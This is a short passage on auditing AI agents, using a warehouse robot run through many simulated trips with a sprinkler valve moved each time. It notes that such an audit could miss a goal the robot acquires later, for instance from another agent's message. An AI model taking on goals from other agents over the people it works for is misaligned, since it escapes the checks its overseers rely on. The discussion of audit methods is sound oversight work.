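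An audit also requires a copy of the agent. The owner of a warehouse robot could run its software through hundreds of simulated trips to the storeroom, with the sprinkler valve in a different place each time. That would not work for a human teammate, who remembers earlier tests and so cannot start each one from the same state. The audit could also miss a goal that the robot picked up later, for instance from another agent's message.
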